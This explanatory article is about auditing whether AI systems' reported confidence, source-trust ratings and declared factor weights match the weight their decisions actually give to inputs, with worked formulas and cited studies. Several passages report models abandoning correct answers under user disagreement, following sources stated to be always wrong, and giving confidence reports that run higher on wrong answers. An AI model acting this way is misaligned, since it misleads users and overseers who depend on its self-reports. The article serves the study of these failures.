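# Mismatch between the confidence AI systems report and the weight their decisions give to inputs

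## What reported scores claim and what a decision weight is

AI systems often report numbers with their outputs, such as how likely an answer is to be right, how trustworthy a source is, or how much each factor counted in a decision. A mismatch arises when a system makes decisions as if those numbers were different. Anyone who uses the numbers, for instance to choose which outputs to check by hand, needs to know whether the system's decisions are consistent with them. Most research concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions.

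Suppose a company asks an LLM assistant to choose between two suppliers. The assistant reads five documents, rates one of them, an anonymous forum post, 2 out of 10 for reliability, and recommends supplier A. When an employee deletes the post and repeats the request, the assistant recommends supplier B. If the reversal holds up over repeated runs (LLM output varies by chance), the post influenced the recommendation. It is harder to tell whether it had more influence than a rating of 2 out of 10 justifies. If the other four documents supported the two suppliers about equally, a very small influence would be enough to change the recommendation, and the reversal would be consistent with the low rating.

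*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports an experiment in which models read a workplace message thread where four sources disagreed about a figure. In one run, the consensus on customer retention was about 82%, while a lone analyst put it at 49% with an impossibly narrow margin of error, 48.97 to 49.03. In its reasoning text, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the margin as suspicious but resolved to "give significant weight" to the analyst anyway. It arrived at 52–55%, more than four fifths of the way from the consensus to the analyst's number. The analyst's message also described a plausible method, which deserves some weight. But across the six models in the study, adding impossible statistics to such a description increased its influence on the estimate about three quarters as much as adding valid ones did. On the retention task, Sonnet's reasoning questioned the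 impossible margin in 29% of runs and still endorsed the source in about half of those.

### Four kinds of score

Reported confidence is about the system's own answer: "85% sure" means that the answer has an 85% chance of being right.

A trust rating is about a source, such as a website, an adviser or a software tool. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight LLMs to rate from 1 to 100 how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks.

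A declared weight is the stated importance of a factor in a decision. An assistant comparing flats may report weights of 60 for quiet and 40 for daylight, or its operator may give it the criteria with those weights already fixed.

The amount of evidence behind a belief is easy to confuse with confidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin to show the difference. An observer who starts with no idea of the coin's bias, and has seen k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. An observer who has seen one head in two tosses therefore reports 0.5, and so does one who has seen twenty heads in forty. If the coin then lands heads once more, the first observer moves to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Before that toss, only a statement of how much evidence each had would have distinguished them, because their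 reported probabilities were the same.

Systems also produce these scores in different ways. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the developer exposes these probabilities, an auditor can read confidence from them directly. An auditor can also ask the model how confident it is. The model then writes "85%" the same way it writes any other text, and the procedure doesn't ensure that this number agrees with the token probabilities.

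Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, compared written confidence with token probabilities in four families of open models. They measured the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Written confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, meaning it tended to be higher for wrong answers, while a measure of the spread of token probabilities scored 0.757. This tendency may be weaker on ordinary questions, because the test included questions about invented syndromes and conference talks that never took place, and written confidence was highest on those.

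A separate component can also do the scoring. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), a system for answering questions from retrieved documents, an evaluator model gives each document a credibility score from 0 to 10, and another model then writes the answer. The score in such a design is an input that the answering model may or may not use, rather than a self-report.

Asking for a score can change the decision. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, found that LLMs acted on false notices less often when they had first been asked to rate the notices' credibility.

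### Decision weight

The decision weight of an input is how much the decision changes when we intervene to change that input and hold everything else fixed. It does not depend on what the system writes about the input or on whether the system can describe the input correctly.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested separately whether models could identify the source with the better track record and how much track records affected their choices. In each scenario, one source supported answer A and the other supported answer B. The researchers swapped the sources' track records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how far the share of choices for B moved. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better record. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5% of the time, but the swap moved its choices by 0 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol identified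 it every time, and its choices moved by 100 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified it 98.8% of the time, and its choices moved by 33 points. Qwen3.8-27B's choices did respond to the timing of events, shifting by 44 points when the researchers varied it.

Decision weights are different from a network's parameters, which engineers also call "weights". Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that multiply signals inside the network. A large model has billions of them. They stay the same from one request to the next, and no single one represents the forum post. A decision weight belongs to an input in a particular setting, so the same post could have a large weight beside four inconclusive documents and almost none beside an audited report.

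Counting reversals is a crude way to measure an input's weight, because an input can make an option much more or less likely without changing which option is most likely. Percentage points are better, but they compress changes near 0% and 100%, so researchers often use log-odds. If p is the probability of choosing an option, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a document raises the probability of choosing supplier A from 50% to 80%. The odds go from 1 to 4, and the log-odds rise by log 4, about 1.39. If the document instead raises the probability from 90% to 97.3%, the odds go from 9 to 36, and the log-odds again rise by about 1.39. The odds quadruple in both cases, although the first change is 30 percentage points and the second is about 7.

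The log-odds scale suits evidence because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Under that rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a fixed number called the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) therefore measures the weight of a series of findings as the running sum of the log-odds changes they cause. The sum starts at zero whatever the model's initial odds, and for an ideal Bayesian reasoner it equals the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

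Some LLM behaviour also fits the log-odds scale. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions and compared how often three small models chose X with and without the hint. The average log-odds shift was roughly the same for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%, although the shift varied a great deal between individual questions. The next section describes other ways of estimating a decision weight, which suit numerical estimates and decisions with many factors.

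### Calibration is a separate matter

A system is calibrated when its reported confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Much of the literature on whether to believe an AI system's numbers is about calibration, and it is tempting to treat a well-calibrated system as one that reports honestly on itself in general. A small example shows why that does not follow:

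- A diagnostic system gives 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence, and 80 turn out to be right.
- It reports that the blood test decided each case, but altering the blood test never changes a diagnosis and altering the hospital's name often does.

The system is perfectly calibrated but wrong about what it relied on. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Self-Interpretability*. Accurate confidence means that a model can tell whether its output is correct, which it could do by inspecting the output or by common sense, without any information about how it reached the answer. Conversely, a system could report exactly how much it relied on the blood test and still be far too confident in its diagnoses.

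### From a score to an expected weight

To find a mismatch, an auditor needs to compare the decision weight a system gave an input with the weight implied by the system's score, in the same units. Working out the implied weight requires a rule for converting scores into weights.

The most exact rule is Bayes' rule with a declared error rate. Guo and colleagues worked it out for questions with four options. Suppose the prompt states that a source is right with probability r, and that when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random. The source names option X. If X is correct, the chance of that was r. If X is incorrect, the source had to make a mistake, with probability 1 − r, and then land on X out of three wrong options, so the chance was (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the odds of X should grow, and the log-odds of X should therefore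 shift by

log(3r/(1 − r)).

For a source that is right 70% of the time, the factor is 7 and the shift is about 1.95. At 25%, the source is no better than guessing and the shift is zero. Below 25%, the shift is negative, because a source that does worse than chance is evidence against the answer it gives. Two of the models, with about 2 billion parameters each, moved towards the hint even at 25% and below. Below 25%, that shift has the wrong sign, which is harder to explain away than a shift of the wrong size.

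The formula assumes that the model treats the description of the source as accurate and that the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. If both tend to fail on the same questions, agreement between them is weaker evidence. A similar rule applies when someone states how much evidence a belief rests on. If they report 40 tosses, ten new tosses should count for a quarter as much as the old record.

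The usual rule for declared weights is a weighted sum. The system multiplies each factor's value by its weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Plunkett and colleagues trained models on choices that followed such a rule, with five attributes per decision and a random weight between −100 and 100 on each. If quiet counts for 60 and daylight for 40, and both run from 0 to 10, then one extra point of quiet should make up for the loss of one and a half points of daylight, which an auditor can test directly. The scales have to be explicit, because "Rent counts for 60" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whether a unit of rent is one pound or one step on a ten-point scale.

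Many scores, including most trust ratings, come with neither rule. If one source is rated 80 and another 60, the ratings imply only that the first should count for more, other things being equal, not that it should move a decision by a third more. Bo and colleagues tested such an ordering by comparing models' trust ratings with their choices in a betting task. The models, which dated from mid-2024 or earlier, had rated human experts above algorithms. The researchers then showed them ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet on one. The models bet on the algorithm more often, although the expert was the better predictor just as often. Their bets thus reversed the order of their ratings, a mismatch that can be seen without a rule about size. The comparison is loose, however, because the models saw a performance record only when they were betting.

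Without a rule that fixes how much an input should shift a decision, an auditor can test only the direction and rank of the shifts. In the supplier case, "2 out of 10 for reliability" is not an error rate, so the auditor cannot calculate how much the forum post should have shifted the recommendation. The auditor could attribute the same text to a source the assistant rates 9 and check whether the recommendation shifts more than it did for the forum post. If it shifts less, the ranking fails the test. If the assistant had reported that posts on that forum are right 20% of the time, and how the others are wrong, the auditor could have tested the size of the shift too.

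### The question in human psychology

Psychologists were comparing people's reported reasons with the weights behind their judgments long before anyone could ask a machine for its reasons. The best-known paper on this is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

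A second study, by Nisbett and Bellows, compared reported influence with actual influence. Students read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five things, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The students then judged her and reported how each factor had affected their judgments. For judgments of her intelligence, the reported effects correlated .94 with the real ones. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −.31, .14 and .11. Other people, who never saw the file and only guessed how such factors would affect someone, did as well as the students, reaching .98 for intelligence. Each correlation rests on only five factors, so the individual figures are rough. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments using common theories about what influences what, and are right when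 the theory is right. An accurate report therefore shows inner access only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Nisbett and Wilson granted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson were repeating an old view that newer studies had not confirmed. They taught students to price diamonds from four attributes, using a formula the students never saw, and then asked how much each attribute mattered. Overall, prices computed from the students' reported weights were close to those from the true formula. But for three of the nine students in the first experiment, the reported weights did not match the weights implied by their own price estimates.

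The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge is Morris, Carlson and colleagues' (2025) *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Correlations between reported and actual weights averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for films. Participants also did better than observers who had seen all their choices, a test that the students in 1977 failed. Around half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve, but the averages were still .75 and .82 without them.

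Morris and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to researchers' assumption in the 1970s and 1980s that everyone chooses by adding up all the attributes in a weighted sum. Only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants chose that way, and the rest took shortcuts such as looking at one attribute alone. A person who accurately describes a shortcut will look mistaken to a researcher who has fitted a weighted sum, so some of the apparent poor self-knowledge in the older studies may have come from the researchers' wrong assumption.

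## How to measure the weight a decision gives an input

Researchers can assume the wrong decision rule for an AI system as easily as for a person, so an auditor needs a measure that suits the decision and a way to notice when the measure's assumptions fail. Few outsiders have the access needed to examine a model's attention or internal activity, but an auditor can learn a lot by changing inputs and recording outputs. The simplest procedure is to edit a request and send it again. Others require a first estimate from the system, or cases that the auditor writes from scratch.

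### Changing one input

The auditor sends the same request many times with the input and many times without it, counts how often the system picks the option of interest, and subtracts the log-odds of that option without the input from the log-odds with it. Suppose a bank's assistant approves a loan application in 50 of 100 runs without a letter from the applicant's employer, and in 80 of 100 runs with the letter. The letter's log-odds shift is log(80/20) − log(50/50) = log 4, or about 1.39.

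If the developer exposes token probabilities and the model answers immediately, a single request can replace the repeated runs. But many models reason in text before they answer, and a probability read at the end of one chain of reasoning describes only that chain. Guo and colleagues therefore sampled complete responses and counted the final answers. They collected 500 responses per question and condition for two of their models and 200 for the third.

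Counts cause trouble when the system picks an option always or never. If the assistant approves all 100 applications, the odds are 100 to 0 and the log-odds are infinite. The usual remedy, which Guo and colleagues applied, is to add half a count to each side. For an option chosen k times in n runs, the estimate becomes

log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)).

This adjustment barely changes the loan example, where the shift falls from 1.39 to 1.37. With 100 approvals out of 100, it changes the log-odds from infinity to log(100.5/0.5), or about 5.3.

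The correction also limits how large an estimate can be. With 500 runs, no log-odds estimate can exceed log 1001, about 6.9. Suppose an option starts at a true log-odds of 6 (99.75%) and an input raises it to 8 (99.97%). The true shift is 2, but the measured shift would average less than half of that, because in most samples of 500 the system would pick the option every time after the change. If the system never picks the option, with or without the input, the estimated shift is zero regardless of the true shift. Guo and colleagues simulated models whose true shift had the same average at every starting probability, and the measured shifts were still smaller near 0 and 1. Finding the same pattern in an audit is therefore weak evidence that the system gives the input less weight in clear-cut cases. It is safer to estimate the shift from cases that start between about 10% and 90%, and to report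 how many cases fall outside that range.

Using the same baseline runs to estimate both the starting probability and the shift can make a plot of shift against starting probability slope downwards by chance. If the baseline sample happens to contain too many approvals, the starting probability looks too high and the shift looks too small. Guo and colleagues split the baseline runs into halves, took the starting probability from one half and the shift from the other, and then swapped the halves. Sharing baseline runs between two sources also makes the sources look more alike than they are. In SmolLM3, a small open model, the correlation between the shifts after a friend's hint and after a dog's hint fell from 0.86 to 0.78 when each had its own baseline runs.

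### Starting points, controls and wording

Many persuasion studies report only the flip rate, which is how often a model abandons its answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) show why this is a poor measure of weight in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study of models' tendency to go along with the user. They gave 56 open models two-option questions and computed the margin log P(true answer) − log P(false answer), averaged over both orders of the options, before and after someone endorsed the false answer. A model flips only if the endorsement lowers the margin by more than its starting value. If the endorsement lowers one model's margin from 3 to 1 and another's from 1 to −0.5, only the second model flips. The flip rate would rank that model as more easily influenced, although its margin moved less.

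A model whose log-odds are generally more extreme tends to shift further under the same pressure. To compare models, De Marez and colleagues therefore also divided each shift by the standard deviation of that model's starting margins. They included control messages, such as a user mentioning a PhD without endorsing any answer. These flipped fewer than 1% of answers, while messages that endorsed the false answer flipped 17% to 55%, so the endorsement caused the flips, not the extra sentence alone.

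A change in percentage points also depends on both the starting probability and the strength of the push. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had eleven commercial models judge 240 short moral stories, then replayed each model's answer to it with and without one added line of disagreement and compared the results. When the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories where the model's own answers were divided than on stories where it had answered the same way all 21 times. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten most divided stories and 26 points overall. The percentage scale would produce some of this gap by itself, since a log-odds shift of 1.39 adds 30 points at 50% but about 3 points at 1%. We can't tell how much from Huang and Zhang's data, because a model that gives 21 identical answers could still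 have a true minority share of up to 13%, which leaves the starting log-odds very uncertain.

The control should match the treatment in everything except the input, so it also needs the second request for an answer. Some models change their answers just because they are asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time in some conditions, with no disagreement in the conversation. Comparing the answer after an input with the first answer would count all of these changes as the input's influence.

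Deleting an input also shortens the prompt, and length alone can affect the decision. In one test, Huang and Zhang placed a written rationale next to the model's earlier answer, which made some models less likely to abandon that answer. Filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument had much of the same effect. To measure the weight of a document's content, an auditor should therefore try both deleting the document and replacing it with neutral text of similar length, then check whether the two estimates agree.

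A single log-odds shift summarises an input well only if the shift is roughly the same wherever the system starts. To check, the auditor can fit a line across many cases:

final log-odds = c × starting log-odds + e.

If c is 1, the input adds e wherever the model starts. Guo and colleagues estimated c at 0.92 to 1.09 for their three small models. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied arithmetic problems for which a calculator or a user proposed an answer, and found the equivalent of c to be between 0.20 and 0.65 across nine models. Those models discounted what they had previously favoured as well as moving towards the proposal. With c = 0.4 and e = 2, a model that starts undecided shifts by 2. One that starts at −3 ends at 0.8, a shift of 3.8, and one that starts at +3 ends at 3.2, a shift of only 0.2. Because no single number describes the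 weight of such an input, the auditor should report both c and e. The studies used different tasks and methods (Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities of answers directly, while Guo and colleagues counted answers after open-ended reasoning), and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

Removing inputs one at a time can understate their weight when they repeat each other. If two documents in the loan file both state the applicant's income, deleting either one may change nothing, because the other still supplies the figure, but deleting both might reverse the decision. Adding documents one at a time and summing their separate effects can overstate their combined weight. Kawada and Kellis found that successive pieces of evidence moved models by less than the sum of their individual effects, and that the order mattered. Testing inputs in pairs as well as singly exposes both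 errors.

Finally, a measured weight may be specific to one phrasing of the input. Huang and Zhang used three strengths of contrary opinion, such as a user saying how confident they are that the action was wrong, and three strengths of plain challenge, which dispute the answer without offering another. Within each group, the models ranked similarly whichever line was used, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.88, but the average correlation between the groups was −0.01. The fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points and a hedged challenge moved it by 5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13 points under the opinion and 22 under the challenge. These results therefore don't give a single weight for a user's disagreement. The required answer format also changed the rankings, far more for challenges than for opinions. An auditor needs to test several wordings and at least two answer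 formats before attributing a weight to the input itself.

### Weight of advice

Some decisions produce a number, such as a sales forecast or a valuation. The auditor can then ask for a first estimate, supply advice and ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 130, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the system ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means it adopted the advice completely.

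This measure captures influence because it includes the first estimate. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review how researchers measure people's reliance on AI and note that simple agreement includes cases where the person would have reached the same answer alone. The same objection applies to machine studies that measure closeness. *Human aversion?* (2025) gave an LLM predictions from two advisers and treated the one whose prediction was nearer to the LLM's final answer as having more weight. By closeness alone, an adviser who shared the model's prior view would score highly without having changed its answer.

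The auditor can also use weight of advice to infer how much a system trusts an adviser. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, consider a decision-maker who weights estimates in proportion to their perceived precision (the inverse of the variance of their errors). If this decision-maker gives advice a weight of w, the advice seems w/(1 − w) times as precise as the first estimate. A weight of 0.75 means the advice seems three times as precise, and a weight of 0.5 means the two seem equally precise. If the averaging model fits the system, the auditor can compare this ratio with what the system said about the adviser.

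The formula becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is nearly zero. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment on people using LLM advice, one person first estimated 600, received the advice 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. One such value can distort an average. That study dropped weights with a magnitude over 5. Liu and Sinchaisri, whose 69 participants made forecasts with help from different advisers, kept only rounds where the advice was at least five units away and cut off weights below 0 and above 1. They then tried other thresholds, with and without the cut-off, and the averages stayed between 0.38 and 0.45. This check takes little effort and is worth copying. Cutting off extreme values hides cases where the system moved away from the advice or overshot it, so the auditor should count those separately.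 An auditor who writes the advice can avoid small denominators by placing it at a set distance from each first estimate.

Averages can mislead even without outliers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people tended either to adopt the advice or to largely keep their own answer, so a mean weight of 0.5 would describe almost none of them. The same could happen with an LLM that copies the advice in half its runs and ignores it in the rest, and only a plot of the individual weights would show the two groups.

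LLMs require two extra controls. An LLM's second estimate can differ from its first even without advice, so the auditor should also ask again without giving any. If the unadvised second estimates average 110 in the example above, 110 is the better starting point and the weight falls to 20/30, or 0.67. The model may also stay close to its first estimate because it can see it in the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) isolated this effect by hiding the model's initial answer in some conditions. With the answer hidden, the model still cut its confidence after opposing advice by more than Bayes' rule would justify. Comparing the hidden and visible conditions shows how much of a low weight of advice comes from the model seeing its earlier answer.

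With several advisers, the single ratio no longer works because the final estimate reflects all of them. Liu and Sinchaisri fitted the final forecast as a weighted average of the participant's first forecast and recommendations from two AIs, with weights that add up to 1. Their estimates imply weights of about 35% for the first forecast, 37% for the company's AI and 28% for a personal AI. This method only works if the advisers' distances from the first estimate vary separately. If both advisers always recommend going 40 higher, the auditor cannot tell which one the system followed. Weights that swing between the advisers when the auditor removes a few cases are a sign of this problem.

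### Regression on randomised cases

When a decision depends on many factors at once, deleting them one by one is slow and depends on what else is in the file. A better approach is to invent many cases, set every attribute at random and recover all the weights together. For a choice between options A and B, the standard model is logistic regression:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ.

Here p is the probability of choosing A, each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, and each β is the decision weight of that attribute, in log-odds per unit of difference. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) used this design with four attributes. Each attribute was low, medium or high, coded −1, 0 and 1, so differences could range from −2 to 2. The model answered each prompt three times, and the regression used the number of times it chose A.

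The units of d determine what the weights mean. In one task, Plunkett and colleagues had their models choose between vacuum systems that differed in suction power (in air watts) and hose length (in feet). Suppose a regression on the raw figures gives weights of 0.005 per air watt and 0.05 per foot. If suction varies by 600 air watts across the cases and hose length by 30 feet, going from worst to best adds 3 to the log-odds for suction and only 1.5 for the hose, even though the weight per foot is ten times the weight per air watt. Plunkett and colleagues therefore divided every difference by the attribute's range. The standardised weight then depends on that range, so halving the range of suction power in the test cases would halve its weight even if the system did not change. An auditor should state the ranges and choose them to match those the system was using when it reported its weights.

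Even standardised coefficients are hard to compare between systems, because they also reflect how consistently a system chooses. A model that makes the same trade-offs but more erratically will have smaller coefficients on everything. Ratios of coefficients avoid this problem. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) converted coefficients into willingness to pay by dividing each attribute's weight by the weight of price. People valued each extra floor at about HK$22, and all the models valued it at much less. If a system follows a rule perfectly, its estimated coefficients can grow towards infinity, as a log-odds does with 100 approvals out of 100. Plunkett and colleagues kept the estimates finite by giving each coefficient a prior distribution centred on zero.

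The intercept β₀ captures any preference for the label A itself. The willingness-to-pay study found such a preference in every model. An auditor should randomise which option gets which label, because a fixed arrangement would mix this preference with the effects of the attributes.

If the output is a score, ordinary linear regression replaces logistic regression, and each weight is a slope. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) measured how far numerical financial advice shifted for each one-level change in a client's stated attitude to risk. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) regressed a model's ratings of job candidates on their characteristics.

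Randomisation matters more than the form of the equation. In real applications, experience tends to correlate with age and salary, so a regression may not show which one a model used. When the auditor randomises each attribute independently, each coefficient estimates the average effect of changing that attribute. The hiring study notes that this holds even if the model does not add up attributes.

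An average weight can still misrepresent the rule a model follows. In the hiring study, candidates with more experience than the job required gained 0.07 points, while those with less lost 2.25. A single slope for experience would suggest that every extra step helps, when the model was mostly applying a minimum requirement. The pattern was visible because the study fitted a separate coefficient for each level. Interactions between attributes are harder to detect. Suppose a model rejects everyone below the required experience and ranks the others by reputation. A weighted sum would give moderate weight to both, although reputation has no effect on the rejected candidates and determines the ranking of the rest. To detect this, the auditor can add products of attributes to the equation, or test whether a simple shortcut predicts new cases better than the weighted sum. If the weighted sum predicts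 new choices poorly, its coefficients are a weak basis for calling a report wrong. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* therefore treats its fitted model as a reconstruction of the decision, not as ground truth.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) shows how to test whether such weights depend on presentation. After a main experiment of 3,024 trials, the researchers reran subsets of the same hotel choices with a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness), output format, persona text or page layout. Because the hotels were identical, any difference in the weights had to come from the change in presentation or from chance. The researchers excluded answers that were still unusable after two retries, then tested whether failures were more common for some hotels than others. Without that test, a model that refuses or garbles certain cases could appear indifferent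 to the attribute that causes the failures.

### Swapping source labels

An auditor can measure the weight a model gives to a source's identity, as opposed to the content it supplies, by keeping the text fixed and changing the attribution. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one fact about a person, place or product. These were fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge of the right answer. The researchers first measured the probability of choosing each table's answer when no sources were given. They then attributed the tables to sources such as a government agency, a newspaper or a social media user, and recorded how the probabilities changed.

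The main risk is the order of the tables, since many of the models strongly favoured either the first table or the second. Schuster and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders. The invented figures below show why, giving the probability (with log-odds in brackets) that a model picks table A's answer when one table has a government label and the other a forum label.

| | A has the government label | A has the forum label |
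|---|---|---|
| A comes first | 83% (1.6) | 65% (0.6) |
| A comes second | 45% (−0.2) | 23% (−1.2) |

The average log-odds in the two columns are 0.7 and −0.3, so giving A the government label instead of the forum label shifts the model's log-odds by 1.0. An auditor who always put the government table first would see only the 83% and the 23%, and would report a shift of 2.8, nearly three times the correct figure.

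Averaging over both orders cancels a position effect only if the labels can still change the model's choice. If the model picks the first table almost every time, the labels appear to have no weight in either order. Schuster and colleagues found a correlation of −0.4 between the strength of a model's position bias and the strength of its source preferences, and they regard their estimates as conservative for this reason. Their measure is also a difference in probability, which shrinks near 0% and 100%. Computing log-odds from the same probabilities would reduce this compression, and using token probabilities avoids the ceiling that comes from counting a limited number of runs.

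Repeating a claim can outweigh the label that names its source. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, with the same user named both times, the models' preferences moved by an average of 30 percentage points, and every model switched from the government's answer to the user's. Naming two different users above a single copy of the table moved preferences by only 6 points, so the repeated text mattered far more than the number of people behind it. A source that other documents quote will therefore look more trusted than it is, unless the auditor equalises how often each claim appears.

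The source rankings were less sensitive to wording than Huang and Zhang's rankings of models. Replacing the answer letters A and B with 1 and 2 left the order of source types unchanged for 12 of the 13 models, and rephrasing the instruction left it unchanged for 10.

### Matching the measure to the score

| Reported score | Suitable measure | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system's own answer | Change in the log-odds of acting on the answer as confidence varies | Few cases at very high or low confidence |
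| Stated error rate of a source | Log-odds shift when the source endorses an option | Ceilings, and whether the shift depends on the starting point |
| Trust rating, where the decision is a choice | Log-odds shift when labels swap and content stays fixed | Position and repeated claims |
| Trust rating, where the decision is a number | Weight of advice | Advice too close to the first estimate |
| Declared weights of several factors | Regression on randomised, standardised attributes | Ranges, interactions and shortcuts |
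| Stated amount of evidence behind a belief | Movement after a fixed set of new observations | Whether the system treats the observations as independent |

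## Checking weight against stated reliability and stated amount of evidence

Probability theory determines how much an input should count if someone states how often its source is right or how many observations a belief rests on. An auditor can therefore calculate the correct decision weight in advance and compare it with the measured one. Without such a figure, the auditor can still ask the model for its own probabilities and check whether they are consistent with each other.

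### What a stated error rate implies

If a source names one of four options, is right with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, the log-odds of the named option should shift by log(3r/(1 − r)). This shift does not depend on the model's starting probability, so the auditor can average the shift over many questions. With K options, the 3 becomes K − 1.

At r = 5% the shift should be −1.85, and at r = 95% it should be 4.04. Raising the stated rate from 5% to 95% should therefore raise the shift by 5.89, which multiplies the odds by 361. The 3 cancels in this difference, so the rise is the same for any number of options. A fixed tendency to follow every hint would also cancel. Comparing a model's measured rise with 5.89 therefore tests whether it gives the stated rate the right weight, even if it generally follows hints too readily.

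The formula can also be inverted to convert a measured log-odds shift into an implied accuracy. A shift of Δ is correct for a source that is right with probability e^Δ/(e^Δ + 3).

### Professors, dogs and predictors

Guo and colleagues ran this comparison on MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each of three small models, they selected 800 questions and one option per question, which could be right or wrong. They made the selection so that the model's probability of choosing the option without an endorsement ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 1. They then added a sentence in which a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog endorsed the option.

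In Qwen 3.5 2B, the professor raised the option's log-odds by an average of 3.86 and the dog by 2.40. In Gemma 4 E2B, the average increases were 3.42 and 2.08. The friend had almost the same effect as the dog. By the reversed formula, Qwen weighted the professor as a source that is right 94% of the time and the dog as one that is right 79% of the time. For Gemma, the figures are 91% and 73%. Nobody had stated an error rate for the dog, so this is not yet a measured mismatch, although 79% is hard to justify for a dog answering exam questions.

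In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues added the missing number to the prompt. They described an independent predictor that is right with a stated probability and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options with equal probability, then gave its prediction. They tested nine stated accuracies on 200 questions per model, keeping the prediction for each question the same so that only the stated accuracy changed. The implied accuracies below come from applying the reversed formula to their average shifts.

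| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen's shift | Accuracy implied by Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift | Accuracy implied by Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 71% | 1.72 | 65% |
| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 85% | 1.68 | 64% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 81% | 1.52 | 60% |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 83% | 1.59 | 62% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 86% | 1.61 | 63% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 90% | 1.68 | 64% |
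| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 95% | 1.91 | 69% |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 96% | 1.95 | 70% |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 96% | 2.10 | 73% |

As the predictor's stated reliability went from 5% to 95%, the shift rose by 1.46 in Qwen, about a quarter of the correct rise, and by 0.40 in Gemma, about a fifteenth. Even when the prompt described the predictor as always wrong, Qwen chose the predicted option in 79% of runs, compared with 49% when there was no prediction.

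An auditor who tested only one accuracy could easily have missed this, because Qwen's shift is almost exactly right at 95%, and Gemma's flat line crosses the correct curve somewhere between 50% and 75%. Testing several accuracies, including at least one below chance, is safer.

Measurement ceilings explain little of the result. They would lower the estimates for highly accurate predictors, but most of Qwen's missing rise is among predictors with low accuracy, where it chose the predicted option in around 80–85% of runs and had plenty of room to choose it less often. The models also don't follow every option that a hint mentions. When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models could act on an explicit denial, but not on an accuracy figure that implied one.

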